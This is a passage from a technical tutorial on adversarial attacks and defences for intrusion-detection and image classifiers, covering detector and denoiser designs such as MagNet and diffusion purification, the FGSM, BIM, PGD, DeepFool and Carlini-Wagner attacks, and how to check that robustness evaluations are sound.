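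Varying the noise is not always enough. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the denoiser of Kalaria and colleagues cut the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 95.4% to 79.0%, because it removed some of the real detail as if it were noise. It raised accuracy under BIM from 0.2% to 36.7%.

Kalaria and colleagues got better results by changing the input in small steps to reduce the denoiser's reconstruction error, stopping once the error fell to the average for clean images. This method kept clean accuracy at 90.7% and raised accuracy under BIM to 70.2%. It hardly changes an input that already has a low error, whereas a single pass through an autoencoder rebuilds every input in full.

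Another way to preserve detail is to connect the encoder's layers directly to the matching layers of the decoder. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* because blurred outputs limited accuracy on clean images. These connections could also carry a perturbation past the narrow middle of the network, so the denoiser has to learn to filter it out.

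### Comparing the classifier's responses

A denoiser's output can be very close to the original flow and still get the wrong label. The toy classifier computes 3\*x1 − 2\*x2 + x3 − 1. Remaining errors of (0.02, −0.02, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.02, −0.02) have the same squared loss, but the first changes the classifier's score by 0.12 and the second doesn't change it.

Liao, Liang and colleagues dealt with this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). They found that ordinary denoisers did reduce the noise in an image, but that even tiny differences grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. Their loss therefore compares what the classifier computes from the denoised input, x̂, with what it computes from the clean one:

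L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here f_l is the values at layer l of the classifier, and the double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes three variants. The first compares the values at the last convolutional layer, the second compares the logits, and the third instead uses the classification error on the denoised image, which requires true labels.

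With such a loss, the denoiser's output only has to produce the right response from one classifier and need not resemble a real flow. An operator may therefore not be able to interpret it, and replacing the classifier may mean retraining the denoiser. Li, Tian and colleagues measured the second problem on MNIST by training a denoiser against one classifier and then using it to protect four others. Under PGD, accuracy was 94.8% with the original classifier, 88% to 91% with three of similar design, and 71.8% with one of a very different design. Training against three classifiers at once raised the 71.8% to 85.4%.

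Their loss adds the classification error on adversarial inputs to λ times the reconstruction error on clean ones, so a larger λ gives clean inputs more weight. They also generated new adversarial examples throughout training, each aimed at the denoiser and classifier together. This made the denoiser much harder to attack but reduced accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, even with λ = 1, clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 63.5%. Accuracy was 43.6% under PGD and 0.2% under the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker knew the whole system.

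### Three ways to join the detector and denoiser

A defender can combine the two stages in three main ways:

- *Reject flagged inputs and denoise the rest.* MagNet uses this order.
- *Denoise only flagged inputs* and send the others to the classifier unchanged. ROLDEF, a defence for intrusion detection, works this way.
- *Denoise everything*, with no detector or with one that only raises alarms. Sahay and colleagues did this, as does *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness of intrusion detection*, which puts a denoising autoencoder in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

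Two flows through the toy system show why the choice matters. One is the earlier adversarial flow, (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), which the classifier wrongly labels "video". The toy autoencoder happens to restore it exactly to the original, (0.45, 0.5, 0.55), so the classifier then labels it correctly.

The clean flow is a real video flow, (0.35, 0.3, 0.65), but a faulty meter records it as (0.35, 0.3, 0.77). The classifier scores the faulty reading at 0.22 and correctly labels it "video". The autoencoder changes the reading to (0.29, 0.3, 0.71), which scores −0.02, so the classifier no longer labels it "video".

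The reconstruction errors are 0.07 for the adversarial flow and 0.08 for the clean one. A threshold of 0.05 flags both, and a threshold of 0.10 misses both:

| Arrangement | Adversarial, flagged | Adversarial, missed | Clean, flagged | Clean, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject flagged, denoise the rest | Rejected | Correct label | Rejected | Wrong label |
| Denoise only flagged | Correct label | Wrong label | Wrong label | Correct label |
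| Denoise everything | Correct label | Correct label | Wrong label | Wrong label |

This clean flow is a difficult case because it has both a metering fault and a score near the boundary. An accurately measured video flow keeps its correct label in all three arrangements. An attack that stays on the learned surface, such as the earlier attack that lengthened packet gaps, fools the classifier in all three.

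Rejecting flagged inputs makes the attack hardest, because an adversarial flow must evade the detector and still fool the classifier after denoising. If the defender denoises only flagged inputs, the attacker can either stay below the detection threshold and fool the bare classifier, or exceed it and fool the classifier after denoising. With no detector, the attacker only has to fool the classifier after denoising.

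Rejecting flagged inputs harms clean traffic only through false alarms, whereas denoising every input exposes all clean flows to the denoiser's mistakes. If the detector flags 5% of clean flows and denoising causes 10% of clean flows to lose their correct labels, denoising only flagged inputs reduces that loss from 10% to about 0.5%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the autoencoder rebuilds flagged flows worst.

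### MagNet

Meng and Chen designed MagNet for image classifiers, based on two explanations for why adversarial examples work. The first is that some inputs are so unlike the training data that no label fits, yet the classifier must choose one. The second is that other inputs lie close to ordinary data, in places where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet's detectors reject the distant inputs, and its denoiser, which Meng and Chen call the reformer, moves the nearby ones back towards ordinary data.

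The defence leaves the classifier unchanged and trains its autoencoders only on clean images. It can run several detectors at once and rejects an input if any of them flags it. For MNIST, Meng and Chen used two detectors based on reconstruction error, each set to flag at most 0.1% of clean validation images. For CIFAR-10, they used one such detector, set to flag at most 0.5%, and two based on the divergence between the classifier's outputs, at temperatures 10 and 40, each set to flag at most 1%. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder with Gaussian noise of size 0.025.

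In the main test, the attacker knew everything about the classifier and nothing about MagNet's parameters. This selection of results gives accuracy without and with the defence; the L0 norm in the last row counts how many pixels the attack changed:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, larger of two budgets | 91.1% → 100.0% | 40.5% → 100.0% |
| BIM with an L2 limit, larger budget | 76.6% → 100.0% | 6.6% → 83.3% |
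| DeepFool | 19.1% → 99.4% | 4.5% → 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0% → 99.5% | 0.0% → 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.0% → 92.0% | 0.0% → 77.5% |

With MagNet, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. MagNet scored higher on most of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones because the scoring rule counts rejecting an adversarial image as correct but rejecting a clean one as an error. Some of the attacks were also very weak. The undefended classifier still had 96.8% accuracy under FGSM with the smaller budget on MNIST.

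Meng and Chen also varied how confidently the Carlini-Wagner examples fooled the classifier. Low-confidence examples stayed close to ordinary images, and the reformer corrected most of them. High-confidence examples needed larger changes, which the detectors caught. At intermediate confidence, the reformer was becoming less effective and the detectors were not yet fully effective, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 dipped but stayed above 80%. An attacker who knew about both stages would choose confidence levels in this range.

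When Meng and Chen let the attacker use the reformer's parameters, every adversarial example fooled it. They argued that no available defence could prevent this, and proposed a grey-box threat model instead. A grey-box attacker knows the defence's architecture, training data and training procedure, but not its final parameters. To keep those parameters unpredictable, MagNet trains several autoencoders and picks one at random at run time. The training loss for n autoencoders rewards them for differing from their average output:

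L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, AEᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(AEᵢ(x), mean of all AEⱼ(x))

MSE is the mean squared error. A larger α makes the autoencoders more diverse but worse at rebuilding their inputs. Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10 with α = 0.2. They removed the detectors because the published Carlini-Wagner attack could not handle several networks that make separate decisions, and they aimed the attack at one autoencoder at a time. Accuracy was about 0% when MagNet used the targeted autoencoder and above 90% when it used a different one. Picking an autoencoder at random gave an accuracy of about 81%.

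That figure is mostly due to chance, since the defence avoids the targeted autoencoder seven times out of eight. If the defence picks again for every input, an attacker who can send the same input ten times has about a 74% chance of hitting the targeted autoencoder at least once. The test also left out an attacker who trains similar autoencoders and looks for one perturbation that fools them all. Li, Tian and colleagues note that later attacks showed that MagNet offers no security against an attacker who knows the whole system.

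### Diffusion models as denoisers for intrusion detection

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained on many noise levels and applied in many small steps. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024) placed one in front of a neural network that separates benign from malicious flows. They denoised every input and used no detector.

The forward process adds a little Gaussian noise at each step, with a variance βₜ that follows a schedule. If ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − βᵢ) over the first t steps, and z is standard Gaussian noise, the result after t steps is:

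xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

A neural network learns to predict the noise, and the reverse process uses its predictions to remove the noise one step at a time. The reverse process starts from pure noise when generating new data, but to purify a flow, the defender stops the forward process after t steps and then runs the reverse process for the same number of steps. The added noise should mask the perturbation but leave enough information to reconstruct the flow.

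The choice of t therefore strongly affects accuracy. On UNSW-NB15, the undefended network had 86% accuracy on clean flows and 2% under FGSM with a budget of 0.03. Accuracy under attack peaked at 78% after 44 of a possible 1,000 steps, when accuracy on clean flows was 80%. With more steps both figures fell, and after about 600 the rebuilt flows were too degraded to classify. Larger perturbations needed more steps, which reduced accuracy further.

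Merzouk and colleagues conclude that the best amount of noise depends on the perturbation, not on the number of steps in the schedule. They point out that the best total variance was close to 0.03, the same as the attack's budget. But variance is a squared quantity, and the corresponding standard deviation is about 0.17, more than five times the budget. Their best-performing schedule on UNSW-NB15 also peaked after 43 steps with a variance of 0.0001 each, a total of only about 0.004. The attack's budget is therefore a weak guide to setting t for other schedules or attacks.

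They tested five attacks on two datasets. These are the highest accuracies for each, averaged over ten runs:

| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| JSMA, which targets the most influential features | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| BIM | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| FGSM | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.9% | 75.8% |

Carlini-Wagner inputs were the hardest to clean and DeepFool inputs were the easiest, largely because DeepFool stops just past the classifier's boundary. BIM inputs were no harder to clean than FGSM inputs, even though BIM refines its perturbation over 100 small steps.

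The table is somewhat optimistic, because Merzouk and colleagues picked the best t for each attack using the adversarial test flows. On UNSW-NB15, the best t for the Carlini-Wagner attack was 17, while FGSM needed about 2.7 times as many steps. A defender has to choose one t without knowing which attack will come. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, so the results apply to an oblivious attacker. Speed is also a problem, because the network must run once per reverse step and a system that inspects live traffic has little time per flow.

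### Purifying only suspicious traffic

In *MagDDAE* (2026), Nugroho, Mendrofa and colleagues tried to reduce this overhead for a firewall that inspects requests to web services. Their purifier removes noise in one step, and an autoencoder detector selects which requests to purify. Requests whose reconstruction error is below the 95th percentile for benign traffic go straight to the classifier. Those between the 95th and 99th percentiles go through the purifier first, and the system blocks anything above the 99th. In their test, 90.6% of requests skipped purification, 7.8% were purified and 1.6% were blocked.

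The test mixed benign requests, ordinary attacks, adversarial attacks and automatically varied attacks. The undefended firewall missed 607 attacks and MagDDAE missed 393. MagDDAE raised detection under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool from 84% to 94%. Purifying selectively instead of purifying everything cut false alarms from 410 to 141, or by 65.6%.

The undefended firewall's precision of 0.9999 implies about one false alarm, compared with 141 for the defended one. These figures contradict Nugroho and colleagues' conclusion that the defence improves on standard firewalls. Most of the 141 probably come from the blocking rule, because a threshold at the 99th percentile of benign errors would block about 118 of the roughly 11,800 benign requests in the test. Routing also had a longer average inference time than purifying everything (0.299 seconds against 0.090), although the calculated number of operations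 was lower. Adversarial requests with small reconstruction errors still reach the classifier unpurified.

Other recent designs try to keep the features that matter for classification. *Behavior intent modeling of network traffic adversarial examples* (2025) describes a network that infers what a flow is meant to do and uses this to guide a diffusion-based autoencoder. It reports an accuracy gain of more than 13% with no loss of the model's original performance. RADIANT, a 2025 defence for industrial control systems, runs three autoencoders in parallel: one for denoising, one trained on benign traffic and one trained on attacks. Saadouni and colleagues say it combines what the three extract, without training on adversarial examples. Its F1 scores, which balance precision and recall, were 91.4% and 85.9% under two attacks that only query the model.

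Researchers have studied purification much less for network traffic than for images. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, a July 2026 survey, still lists adversarial purification as a "potential direction" for intrusion detection.

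## Testing with FGSM and BIM

Most tests of detectors and denoisers start with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or the basic iterative method (BIM). Both change the input to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within a fixed L-infinity budget, FGSM in one step and BIM in many. Bunzel and Siwakoti, in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, call FGSM a standard baseline and a building block for stronger attacks.

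### Deriving FGSM

Training a classifier means reducing a loss, J(x, y), which is large when the model gives the true label y a low probability. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes x to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived their attack by treating the loss as linear near x:

J(x + d, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

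Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, or how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. Each dᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and each adds its own term to the sum. The loss therefore rises most if every feature moves by the full ε, upwards where gᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative. In one formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attacker then clips any feature that has left its valid range. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), so when a flow has many features, tiny changes to each can add up to a wrong label.

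For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

FGSM moves features that barely affect the loss as far as those that affect it most, so the perturbation is large in the L2 norm and easier to detect. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) presents a detector and purifier for images. It reports that detection worked especially well on FGSM, BIM and random noise, which make larger changes than DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack. FGSM is therefore an easy test for a detector.

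### BIM and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced BIM, which takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Clipping keeps each feature within ε of its original value and within its valid range. For pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel that always moves in the same direction can then change by the full ε a few steps before the end.

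This rule depends on the pixel scale. For traffic features scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 would give an eighth of a step. A tester has to choose α and the step count so that their product is at least ε, then check that doubling the steps doesn't make the attack stronger.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update as BIM but usually starts from a random point within the budget. With an L-infinity budget, its projection step is the same as BIM's clipping. The random start helps when the gradient at the original input is zero or misleading, and repeating the attack from different starts shows whether a single run got stuck. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers.

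In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow and colleagues (2019) consider BIM and PGD so similar that a tester learns more by replacing one with a different kind of attack. They also advise against relying on FGSM alone, because it was designed to show that neural networks behave almost linearly.

Accuracy under FGSM, which takes one step, or BIM, which takes many, measures the damage at a single perturbation budget. Neither attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, and either can miss a successful change within the budget. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy at that budget.

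### FGSM on the toy classifier

The toy flow (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) scores 0.6 and gets the label "video". The score is 3\*x1 − 2\*x2 + x3 − 1, so FGSM lowers it by reducing both byte shares and lengthening the packet gap. With ε = 0.12, the flow becomes (0.48, 0.42, 0.28), its score falls to −0.12 and the label changes. FGSM lowers the score by 6ε, so any ε above 0.1 changes the label.

The two byte shares now add up to 0.76, which no real flow could produce. The toy autoencoder adds 0.12 to each and returns (0.6, 0.42, 0.4). The reconstruction error is 0.170, and the score recovers to 0.36. The projection removes all of the perturbation except the longer packet gap, which lowers the score by 2ε. Projection alone therefore resists FGSM up to ε = 0.3, three times the ε that defeats the bare classifier. This holds only for perturbations computed from the bare classifier, because an attacker who takes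 the gradient through the projection would choose a different direction.

BIM has no advantage over FGSM here. The gradient of the score is (3, −2, 1) everywhere, so every step goes in the same direction, and four BIM steps of 0.03 lead to the same point as one FGSM step of 0.12.

### Why extra steps help on a curved model

The gradient of a neural network can change with its input. Suppose a different classifier labels a flow "video" unless its packet gap is within 0.02 of 0.45, using the score |x2 − 0.45| − 0.02. A flow with a gap of 0.5 scores 0.03. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 shortens the gap to 0.4, which is past the band, and the score is 0.03 again. BIM with steps of 0.02 shortens the gap to 0.48 and then to 0.46, where the score is −0.01 and the label changes. Later steps alternate between 0.44 and 0.46, both inside the band.

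The gradient of a real network often changes over such distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise-linear networks and found that the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many linear pieces. Lines in FGSM directions also crossed more pieces per unit of distance than lines in random directions.

BIM's extra steps can make a large difference. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8 brightness levels, Song and colleagues measured an ordinary network's accuracy at 15% under FGSM and 0% under BIM. Its accuracy was 87% under random noise of the same size.

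### Choices that decide the result

A test can use the gradient of the bare classifier, a surrogate or the whole defended system. Retraining also changes the gradient. *Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods* (Roshan, Zafar and Haque, 2023) tested an intrusion classifier on 90,860 flows from CICIDS2017. FGSM with ε = 0.003 cut its accuracy from 98.54% to 57.59%, and the number of attacks it labelled benign, out of 47,667, rose from 122 to 35,354. Retraining on adversarial examples raised accuracy to 98.70%, but the paper measured this on adversarial flows made for the original network. An attacker with white-box access to the retrained network would compute new ones from its gradient.

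*Feature scaling.* The meaning of ε = 0.1 for a packet count depends on how the defender scaled it. Take a flow of 20 packets, in a training set where counts run from 1 to 10,000 with a standard deviation of 50:

| Scaling | What ε = 0.1 allows | Largest count the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| By range, to between 0 and 1 | About 1,000 packets either way | About 1,020 |
| By standard deviation | 5 packets either way | 25 |
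| By range, after taking logarithms | A factor of about 2.5 either way | About 50 |

Roshan and colleagues say they scaled their data by standard deviation in one place and by range in another, so it is unclear how large a change their 0.003 represents.

A tester can exclude features from the attack by multiplying the FGSM step by a mask of ones and zeros. In the toy system, an attacker who can change only the packet gap lowers the score by 2ε and needs a budget above 0.3 to change the label. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) studied messages between a car's control units. They kept each message's identifier and length fixed, because a car would reject unfamiliar values, and let the attacker change only the eight data bytes. The tester still needs to check separately whether the resulting input could be real traffic.

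Roshan and colleagues list a PGD step size of 10 with their budget of 0.003. If both use the same units, each step moves every feature with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, and the attack cannot settle on values in between. A hundred steps reduced accuracy to 56.81%, less than one percentage point below the result for FGSM. The difference may be small because the network is almost linear over so short a distance, or because the steps are too large to find a stronger attack.

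Testing at a single perturbation budget measures accuracy at only one attack strength. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, and extending the plot until the attack succeeds every time.

### Checking that the attacks work

Three inexpensive checks can reveal a faulty test:

- At the same budget, BIM should do at least as much damage as FGSM.
- Accuracy should fall as ε grows.
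- A very large budget should succeed almost always.

The third check uses a budget of 0.5. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, this budget lets the attacker turn any flow into the one where every feature equals 0.5. A classifier has to give these identical inputs the same label, so its accuracy can't be higher than if it always guessed the most common class.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports results that pass these checks. Its image classifier had 76.31% accuracy under one step of PGD and 43.65% under 20 steps. Raising the budget from 8 brightness levels to 16, 32 and 64 lowered the 20-step accuracy to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0%.

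The CIFAR-10 results of Song and colleagues include a clear failure. These are accuracies at budgets of 2, 8 and 16 brightness levels:

| Network | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33%, 15%, 11% | 10%, 0%, 0% |
| Trained on FGSM examples | 88%, 91%, 91% | 24%, 7%, 0% |
| Trained on BIM examples | 80%, 52%, 34% | 74%, 32%, 6% |
| Ordinary training, with PixelDefend's purifier | 73%, 46%, 24% | 71%, 46%, 25% |

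The FGSM-trained network was slightly more accurate under the larger FGSM budgets than under the smallest, which fails the second check. The BIM results show that the network only appeared robust. This pattern suggests gradient masking, in which the gradient near an input no longer points towards adversarial examples even though they still exist. Carlini and colleagues warn that weak forms of adversarial training can cause it.

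*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests that when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack is probably stuck at a local optimum. BIM's steps may also be too small or too few to use the whole budget. At very large budgets, FGSM can do better because it destroys the input. On photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that BIM was more effective than FGSM only at budgets below about 48 brightness levels. Above that, BIM stopped improving, while FGSM made the pictures unrecognisable even to people.

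Another likely reason BIM did almost no more damage than FGSM against the purifier in the table is that the attacker computed both perturbations from the bare classifier. BIM's extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to that classifier, and this advantage can disappear when the purifier changes the input. This could also explain why BIM inputs were no harder to clean than FGSM inputs for the diffusion purifier of Merzouk and colleagues. For a defended system, the first check is informative only if both attacks use the gradient of the whole system.

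A detector complicates the third check. In the toy system, FGSM produces a reconstruction error of √2·ε. With a detection threshold of 0.10, the detector flags the video flow at any budget above about 0.07, and smaller budgets can't change the label even on the bare classifier. FGSM therefore fails at every budget, although the earlier attack that lengthened the packet gap by 0.35 evades both stages. The check fails because FGSM is too weak to find a successful perturbation that exists within a budget of 0.35.

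Hossain and Moriano offer an example from intrusion detection. They made adversarial messages with a neural network and also tried them on other models. These are the numbers of malicious messages missed, out of 15,195, in an attack on the car's reversing lights, with budgets of 1 and 5 on a byte scale of 0 to 255:

| Model | No attack on the model | FGSM or BIM, either budget | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 5 |
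|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 273 | 273 | 8,936 | 14,433 |
| Neural network | 1,674 | 1,665 | 3,140 | 6,916 |

FGSM and BIM had almost no effect, even with a larger budget. PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random start, so the gap between their results suggests a fault in the FGSM and BIM attacks. The gradient may have been zero at the original messages, which would have prevented FGSM and BIM from changing them. The counts are also hard to reconcile with a second test on malicious and benign messages together, in which raising the FGSM budget from 1 to 5 cut the neural network's score from 0.819 to 0.120, where 0 is no better than chance. A tester who ran only FGSM and BIM on the malicious messages could have concluded that the models were robust.

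Passing the checks doesn't prove that a defence works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence passed these three checks and two others, but an attack that averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise broke it.

### What very small budgets show

*A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, 2026) defends an intrusion classifier with adversarial training and Gaussian data augmentation, which adds randomly perturbed copies of flows to the training data. The defence raised accuracy from 26.49% to 96.57% under FGSM and from 49.61% to 89.20% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The evaluation used values from 0.0001 to 0.0009 for both FGSM's ε and the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence setting.

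On features scaled from 0 to 1, the largest of these budgets is 0.0009. A common choice in image research is 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.031, which is about 35 times as large. In real traffic, a column that can only be 0 or 1 cannot change by 0.0009. If the largest packet count in the training data is 1,000, the budget amounts to less than one packet.

A small ε can also allow a large change. If one flow in the training data has 100,000 packets, a budget of 0.0009 permits 90 extra packets, enough to turn a 10-packet flow into a 100-packet one. *PLAA* (2026) argues that closeness to the original is the wrong limit for malicious traffic, and that obeying the protocol's rules matters most.

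Tests with small budgets are much better at revealing weakness than at demonstrating robustness. The undefended classifier is fragile if a budget of 0.0009 reduces its accuracy to 26.49%, and a larger budget can't improve its worst-case accuracy because it includes every smaller perturbation. The defended accuracy of 96.57% doesn't show how the system would perform at 0.01 or 0.1, which matters because an attacker who can add padding or delay packets has no reason to stay within 0.0009.

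The next test is to run both FGSM and BIM against the retrained model, increasing the budget roughly threefold at a time from 0.0001 to at least 0.5. BIM matters because the defence includes adversarial training, and a network that Song and colleagues trained with FGSM had 91% accuracy under FGSM but 7% under BIM at the same budget.

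## Testing with DeepFool and the boundary attack

DeepFool and the boundary attack search for the smallest change that gives a flow a different label, without the perturbation budget that FGSM and BIM use. The size of that change is recorded as a distance for each flow, which gives a distribution of distances over the test set.

A tester can convert the distances an attack finds into accuracy at any budget. Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten flows correctly, and an attack changes those nine labels at L2 distances of 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.16, 0.21, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.40. At a budget of 0.1 the accuracy is 60%, because six flows need a larger change. It is 40% at 0.2 and 20% at 0.3. One run gives the accuracy at every budget, whereas FGSM or BIM needs a new run for each.

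The conversion holds only for the norm the attack minimises. As with FGSM and BIM, the result is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Papers often report only the median distance, 0.16 in this example, but an attacker who can choose which flow to disguise will prefer one that needs a change of 0.04.

Accuracy under DeepFool is hard to interpret without knowing how far the attack moved each flow. With no limit on that distance, the attack should succeed on nearly every flow, so even a fairly robust classifier should score close to zero.

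### DeepFool on a linear classifier

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear classifier that has two labels. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights, and the sign of the score decides the label. The boundary is the flat surface where the score is 0, and the shortest route to it runs at right angles to the surface, along w. Moving by t·w changes the score by t‖w‖₂², so cancelling the score takes t = −f(x)/‖w‖₂². The step is therefore:

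r = −(f(x)/‖w‖₂²) · w

The shortest perturbation that moves a flow x to the boundary of a linear classifier has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. In the toy classifier, w = (3, −2, 1) and ‖w‖₂² = 14. The video flow (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) scores 0.6, so its distance to the boundary is 0.6/√14, or about 0.160.

This step ends on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. With this 2% overshoot, the toy flow becomes (0.469, 0.387, 0.356) and scores −0.012.

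FGSM had to move every feature by 0.1 to reach the same boundary, an L2 distance of 0.173. DeepFool reaches it with a smaller L2 distance but changes one feature by 0.131, more than FGSM changes any feature. Each attack finds the smallest change in its own norm, which is L-infinity for FGSM and L2 for DeepFool. DeepFool also has an L-infinity version, which divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that gives 0.6/6 = 0.1, the same change per feature as FGSM.

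### Several classes and curved boundaries

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each alternative. If c is the current label and f_k is the score for class k, the estimate is:

distance to k = |f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₂

The attack steps towards the nearest class, which may not be the one with the second-highest score, because the distance to a class is its score gap divided by the norm in the formula. A class that trails by 1.0 with a norm of 2 is 0.5 away, while one that trails by 1.5 with a norm of 5 is only 0.3 away.

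The formula approximates a neural network's curved boundary as flat, so DeepFool recomputes the gradients after each step and continues until the label changes. This took fewer than three steps on the image networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested. In the earlier example, FGSM jumped over the narrow band around a packet gap of 0.45. DeepFool would move the gap from 0.5 to 0.469, just inside the band, and stop there.

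DeepFool takes whichever step looks best at the time, so it may not find the smallest perturbation. Its perturbations were still much smaller than FGSM's. On one MNIST network, they averaged 0.2 times the size of the image, compared with 1.0 for FGSM. The comparison favours DeepFool somewhat, because FGSM used the same perturbation size for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

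DeepFool also cannot target a chosen label, as *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes. This makes no difference if a detector's only labels are "benign" and "malicious". If the detector has a label for each type of attack, DeepFool may change a flow's label from one kind of denial-of-service attack to another, which still raises an alarm, so a tester should count only the malicious flows that end up labelled benign.

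### Why denoisers do well against DeepFool

An input just past the boundary needs only a small change to regain its original label. The toy autoencoder reconstructs the DeepFool flow with an error of 0.124 and raises its score from −0.012 to 0.338, which restores the label "video". Removing about 2% of the perturbation would have been enough. The diffusion purifier of Merzouk and colleagues benefited in the same way.

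The Carlini-Wagner attack lets the tester choose how far past the boundary to go. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it, the attack minimises the squared L2 distance plus a constant times this term:

max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Z_i is the logit for class i and t is the target class. The term stops falling once the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ (kappa), so a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. Carlini and Wagner call the results low-confidence examples when κ is 0 and high-confidence examples when it is large. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that at κ = 0, any slight further change may undo the misclassification.

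In the toy system, setting κ = 0.8 moves the video flow in the same direction as DeepFool, but 2.33 times the distance to the boundary, to (0.3, 0.5, 0.3). The autoencoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which scores exactly 0, so any higher κ defeats the denoiser. However, the reconstruction error rises to 0.283, which makes the flow easier to detect. A detector with a threshold of 0.15 would catch this flow but miss the DeepFool one.

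MagNet's two stages complement each other in the same way, and Meng and Chen measured above 99% accuracy on MNIST at every κ they tested from 0 to 40. But *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet performed worse against EAD, an attack that keeps the sum of the absolute changes small, even when the attacker did not know about the defence. Tests of a defence should therefore use several values of κ and more than one norm.

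### DeepFool on encrypted traffic and in cars

Maarouf and colleagues tested five encrypted-traffic classifiers against DeepFool, PGD and ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from a model's outputs. On data from encrypted remote logins, the three neural networks withstood PGD and ZOO better than the decision tree and nearest-neighbour classifier did, but withstood DeepFool less well. The paper reports F1 scores but not how much each attack changed the flows. DeepFool may have done more damage simply because it could change them more than PGD, which limits the size of its changes.

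Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, adapted DeepFool to the messages between a car's control units. Their detector is a recurrent neural network that reads 20 signals in ten-second windows and flags false data. They made two changes to DeepFool: they clipped each component of the gradient to between −0.95 and 0.95, and they halved every step. These are the mean changes to the signals:

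| Attack | Success rate | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L2 limit | 63% | 67.32 | 4.85 |
| BIM, L2 limit | 68% | 77.89 | 5.04 |
| DeepFool | 99% | 53.66 | 3.54 |
| DeepFool variant | 99% | 38.65 | 3.00 |

The L2 column appears to hold squared distances, because FGSM with the stated L2 limit of 13 could not produce a mean distance of 67.32. If so, the variant shortened the perturbation by about 15%, although the listed values fall by 28%. The test was also small, with 189 windows, only about half of which contained false data.

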